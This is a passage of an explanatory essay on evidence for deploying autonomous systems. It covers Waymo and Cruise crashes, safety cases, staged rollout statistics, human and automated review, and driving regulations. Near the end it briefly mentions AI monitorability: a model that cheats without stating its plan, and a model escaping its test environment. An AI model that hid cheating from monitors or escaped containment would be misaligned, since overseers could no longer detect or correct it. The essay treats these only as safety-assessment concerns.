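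It is harder to say whether a collision in Santa Monica was a failure. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old ran into the road between stopped cars near an elementary school. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She had minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

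Waymo says its car slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before the impact. In the company's simulation of the same situation, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*. This is a reasonable test of how quickly the car reacted, but if the simulated driver also approached at 17 miles per hour, it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving that fast past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the children nearby.

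### Cruise

Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, had a much worse crash in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

Few testers would think of this sequence, so it was probably missing from the simulations. How trials are scored may matter as much as which scenarios they include. If a simulated trial ends at impact, it counts as one collision, whatever the car would have done next. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, and a test of that behavior alone would count it as a success.

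### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is consistent with its recalls. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the failures at school buses and in construction zones caused no reported injuries. Even if the school bus fault had led to ten injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 to 81 percent.

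Waymo also combines all its software releases in one figure. This makes the figure more precise, but a fault that lasts three months, like the one in the August 2025 release, has little effect on a total that covers several years.

As a driverless fleet grows, residents can be right that accidents are increasing while the company is right that its driving is getting safer. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

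The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways, where it had seen the same failure recur, but let the cars keep driving on surface streets.

### How much did simulation contribute?

Waymo's record can't show how much simulation contributed to its low crash rate. Waymo also tested its cars on real roads with people behind the wheel, redesigned the software after failures, chose where and when the cars could drive, and employed staff who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. There is also no similar fleet developed without simulation to compare Waymo's with.

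Waymo's public crash data also compare its cars with human drivers, not with the simulator's predictions. To measure the sim-to-real gap, outsiders would need both the crash rate forecast in simulation before a release went into service and the actual rate afterward. The Chandler reconstructions can't replace such a forecast, because they cover fatal crashes in one city, while the 95 percent reduction covers deaths and serious injuries in five areas.

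The failures don't show that simulation was useless either, because recalls reveal only the faults that testing missed, not those the simulator caught before release.

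## What further evidence would justify deployment?

Waymo never relied on simulation alone. Other safety-critical industries combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. "The robot succeeds 99 percent of the time" would be a poor main claim, because it leaves out where the robot works, what it handles and how bad its failures are. The owner of the warehouse robot might claim instead that when this version of the robot moves dry, rigid boxes in the fenced aisles of this warehouse, it fails at no more than 1 percent of its jobs and injures at most one person per million jobs.

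### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The conditions in that claim make up the robot's operating domain, which carmakers call the operational design domain. Choosing this domain well can help as much as improving the robot. The robot fails on 0.5 percent of real boxes and 10 percent of real soft bags. If it takes only the 7,000 boxes a day and staff handle the 3,000 bags, its failures drop from 335 a day to 35.

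Something has to keep the bags away from the robot. If a sorting machine lets 2 percent of the bags through, the robot gets 60 a day and fails at six. That brings its total to 41 failures in 7,060 jobs, which is still under 0.6 percent.

The owner also needs evidence on each of the five gaps between a simulated score and real reliability:

| Gap | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | The simulator predicts how often the robot makes a dangerous move | Paired real trials, with a dummy in place of a worker |
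| Distribution shift | The robot stays reliable in all the conditions the domain allows | Warehouse records, and tests with dim light, worn labels and a nudged camera |
| Too few trials | The robot makes a dangerous move in at most one job in 10,000 | 30,000 clean trials from the real mix, or fewer that concentrate on risky situations |
| Scoring rule | Jobs marked as successes really are successes | People open a sample of the crates |
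| Different behavior in tests | The robot does as well in ordinary work as in tests | Unannounced checks of ordinary work |

A short test can check the 1 percent claim without a simulator. Suppose the robot moves 1,500 different boxes on the real floor, and people inspect every crate and find eight failures. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.96 percent. At 7,000 boxes a day, the test takes about five hours.

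Simulation is more useful for the injury claim. Completing three million jobs without an injury would take more than a year, and testers should not put workers in the robot's way. Simulated trials can concentrate on the riskiest situations, and paired trials with a dummy, similar to SureSim's, can measure the simulator's error.

Checking the scoring rule takes a large sample. If people open 300 crates that the rule marked as successes and find nothing wrong, up to 1 percent of the marked successes could still be failures, which is twice the robot's failure rate on boxes. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent requires opening 3,000 crates without finding a failure.

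The barrier that cuts the robot's power when somebody comes near also needs testing with this particular robot. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that assessors can't estimate how well a safety monitor works without considering the vehicle it protects. A barrier may stop 300 out of 300 slow approaches and still react too late if this robot's dangerous moves are mostly sudden swings of the arm.

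### Monitoring and fallback

Even a well-tested robot will meet situations that nobody planned for. Engineers often prepare for this with three components, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls the doer, the checker and the fallback. The doer proposes a movement, and the checker approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the fallback takes over and brings the machine to a state of minimal risk. In the warehouse, the checker could reject any movement with an overloaded crate, and the fallback could lower the crate and stop.

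The fallback is a safeguard only if its action is safe in the situation that triggered it. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a drone in the air or a car in fast traffic. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over, which is normally safe.

The checker can reject a safe movement, which wastes time, or approve a dangerous one. Suppose it makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor doesn't know how many were dangerous. The same paper shows that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic, so before the robot starts work, the owner should decide what to record.

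### If the argument is wrong

A safety case can look complete and still contain a mistake. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before a system enters operation can be.

Strigini (2025) shows how a small doubt can dominate the risk. Suppose an argument concludes that a system will have one mishap in ten million missions, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the rate could be one in 100. The assessor's overall probability of a mishap is:

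0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the rate in the original claim. Proving a lower rate in the main argument, such as one in a billion, would barely change this figure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the second term.

Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that rests on different facts. If the assessor can show that the rate would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main argument failed, the second term becomes 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the overall probability drops to about one in 100,000. For the warehouse robot, a backup claim might be that its motors are too weak to cause serious injury, whatever its software does.

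### Expanding in stages

Strigini adds that safe operation under strict monitoring can reduce the remaining doubt. This is the reason to deploy in stages, starting small and expanding only if the results are good.

To see how fast the owner can expand, take an assessor who considers all rates f of dangerous failures equally plausible. After n jobs without such a failure, the chance that the next m jobs also have none is:

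∫(1 − f)ⁿ⁺ᵐ df / ∫(1 − f)ⁿ df = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

On average, the next m jobs will produce m/(n + 2) dangerous failures if nobody stops the robot. After 1,000 clean jobs, this gives:

| Jobs in the next stage | Chance of no dangerous failure | Average number of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 998 |

Doubling the total exposure therefore carries about an even chance of a first failure. Going from 1,000 jobs to about a million takes ten doublings, and the chance of no failures along the way is about 1 in 1,000, whether the owner expands in stages or all at once. But an owner who stops to investigate after each doubling can expect about one failure in a stage, while an owner who jumps straight to a million jobs may have about 1,000.

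Each stage should therefore be small enough that the owner could tolerate the failures it might produce, such as a crushed box but not a crushed worker. The owner can run the first stages at night, when nobody is in the aisles, and count every dangerous move as a failure even though it hurts no one. People would work near the robot only after enough nights without a failure.

Good evidence from before deployment allows larger stages. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference with a single input P, the assessor's prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. After T clean jobs, the chance that the next k × T jobs will also be clean is at least the smallest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of:

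[P + (1 − P) × x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Here x is the chance that a faulty robot would have completed the first T jobs without a dangerous failure. For an owner who wants to be 95 percent confident of a clean stage, Bishop and colleagues' results give these limits after 1,000 clean jobs:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault, P | Largest next stage |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 jobs |
| 50% | 200 jobs |
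| 82% | 1,000 jobs |
| 92% | 5,000 jobs |
| About 95% | 100,000 jobs |

In the last row, nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior probability rather than the 1,000 clean jobs. Simulation, software analysis and closed-course tests can help support that prior. A 99 percent success rate alone can't, because it doesn't show whether any of the failures were dangerous.

As Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, it is rarely plausible that a complex machine-learning system has no dangerous fault. But in a short test, a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect as a failure rate of zero. In one of their examples, a developer is 80 percent confident that its test cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and accepts a 10 percent chance of an accident in each period. The developer can run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after that. Those 13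 car-months of driving support another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

A growing fleet uses up the future driving that its record supports faster than a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so a record that supports k times as much future driving supports only √(k + 1) − 1 times as many future years. With k = 5, one clean year supports about another year and a half, instead of the five years it would support if the fleet stayed the same size. Five clean years support another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if a second factory then doubles the rate of production.

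These calculations assume that the software and the working conditions stay the same. Jobs completed without a mishap in summer are weak evidence of safety in winter, and running 1,000 identical robots for one day tests them only in that day's conditions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the mathematics to new environments and new software versions, provided the assessor can say how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Under the simple method, a single mishap also erases all the confidence gained. That is reasonable early on, but it makes the method useless for a large fleet, which will inevitably have some accidents.

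Limited release can reveal failures tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. The company then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and added monitoring of whole task sequences before restoring limited access.

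### Shadow operation and human review

In shadow operation, the system makes decisions during real work, but a person does the job. This exposes the system to the real mix of situations without letting it do harm.

Running a system alongside staff without acting on its decisions works well when the correct answer becomes known regardless of what the system decides. A camera that labels items as damaged can run this way for months while staff inspect the same items and record which ones are damaged. The method works much less well for a robot arm, because if a worker picks up a bag, nobody learns whether the robot's grip would have held. The robot also never gets into the awkward positions that its own earlier mistakes would have caused.

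The same difficulty arises when a safety driver or an automatic checker intervenes. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity…* explains that assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers would have reacted, and that the result depends on the model they use. In these cases, shadow operation reintroduces the simulator error that the owner wanted to avoid.

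Human review protects people only if the reviewer knows enough to recognize a mistake and has time to stop it. Many users of medical chatbots lack that knowledge, and a reviewer has no time to intervene once a crate is falling.

A low failure rate makes review harder. Suppose a reviewer looks at a photograph of each of the robot's 7,000 boxes a day. At five seconds each, that takes nearly ten hours, and on average only one photograph in 200 shows a failure. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the 35 failures misses three or four a day. If boredom lowers the catch rate to 50 percent, the reviewer misses 17 or 18.

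The owner can measure the reviewer's catch rate by mixing in photographs of known failures, but these must be as hard to spot as the robot's actual failures. A robot and its reviewer may miss the same failures, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A hairline crack that the robot's camera misses may also be hard for a person to see, so a reviewer who catches nine out of ten obvious failures may catch a much smaller share of the robot's.

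When the reviewer is another program, the result also depends on how reliably that program can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from the system's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules for automated driving treats a simulated success rate as enough. The United Nations rules of June 2026 come in two texts. One, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries with different systems, such as the United States, can use the other, a Global Technical Regulation, as a basis for their own rules.

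Besides proving that their simulators are credible, manufacturers must submit a safety case and show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required the safety case to contain claims, arguments and evidence, and required manufacturers to report serious events once the vehicles were in use.

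Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules don't set a single performance threshold. According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits a technology that faces too many possible situations for any fixed test, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the authority that reads the safety case. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the international motoring federation describes the rules as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

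Since 2022, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, has similarly required a credibility assessment for virtual tests. Manufacturers have to show what a simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain.

Industry standards cover other parts of the argument. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a working camera that can't distinguish a white truck from the sky. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity…*, ISO 21448 calls for testing and for measures during operation. UL 4600 helps reviewers examine the evidence behind the safety claims for an autonomous vehicle. Bishop and colleagues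 note that it also calls for developers to keep updating the safety case with data from real operation.

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on the credibility of simulations used for medical devices. It advises manufacturers to specify the question they are using the simulation to answer and how much the decision will depend on the result. The more the decision relies on the simulation, and the worse the consequences of a wrong answer, the more evidence of accuracy the manufacturer should provide. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms, not machine-learning models.

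Older industries differ in how they handle software that nobody can test enough. Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of high-quality development instead of statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both good development and independent checks, including statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets.

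### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies have begun to adopt the same idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new and complex behavior can emerge as models become more capable.

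The proposal consists of initial guidelines that OpenAI wrote for itself, and the company was still working on a framework to formalize them. In November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Its internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

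Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers models subject to California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, but its risk process applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. The September proposal covers training, which comes earlier.

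A safety case for training might show that a model can't escape from its test environment without showing what a customer wants to know, such as whether the model will process 99 percent of insurance claims correctly.

### The cost of waiting

Collecting more evidence takes time, and the delay may harm people. The break-even rule leaves this out because it compares deploying a system with never deploying it. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a case where a moderately reliable machine could reduce the existing risk, because the human activity it replaces is known to be error-prone.

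RAND's *The Enemy of Good* makes the best-known version of this argument. It modeled American road deaths under different policies. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The early policy also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

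Most of that gain would have to come from improvements beyond the initial 10 percent. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If driverless cars did all the driving and stayed 10 percent safer, they would save 3,520 lives a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years. For early release to save half a million, the cars must keep improving after release, and waiting must delay that improvement. If developers could improve the cars just as fast with simulation and small trials, early release would save far fewer lives. An early disaster could also turn the public against the technology and slow its adoption.

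A regulator would also have trouble applying the policy, because nobody can prove a 10 percent improvement in the death rate before release. Kalra and Paddock estimate that proving even a 20 percent improvement takes 11 billion test miles. A car that a regulator believes is 10 percent safer might be 10 percent more dangerous. This uncertainty is a reason to expand deployment in stages and compare injury rates at each stage, since injuries are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths.

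Another objection is that the people who bear the risk may not have agreed to it. The buyer of a driverless car chooses to take the risk, but a pedestrian in front of it doesn't. The cars may also kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose they prevent 300 of 1,000 deaths and cause 200 new ones. There are 100 fewer deaths, but the families of those 200 have reason to complain that their relatives died in somebody else's experiment.

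Supporters of early deployment can reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and that the 300 people who would die during a delay didn't agree to wait. This reply is strong in a city that already has many fatal crashes, but weaker for the warehouse, where the owner gets the savings and the workers get hurt. Asking the workers for consent helps only if they can refuse without losing their jobs.

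An average improvement can also hide the risk of a failure that every copy of a system shares. Suppose driverless cars do all the driving and cause 31,680 deaths a year, 10 percent fewer than human drivers did. That is about 87 a day. If a faulty update then made every car ten times as dangerous for five days, it would cause about 3,900 extra deaths, more than the number of lives the cars save in a year. Human drivers don't all become ten times as dangerous at once. If the company had first installed the update on 1 percent of the cars and found the fault within those five days, it would have caused about 39 extra deaths.
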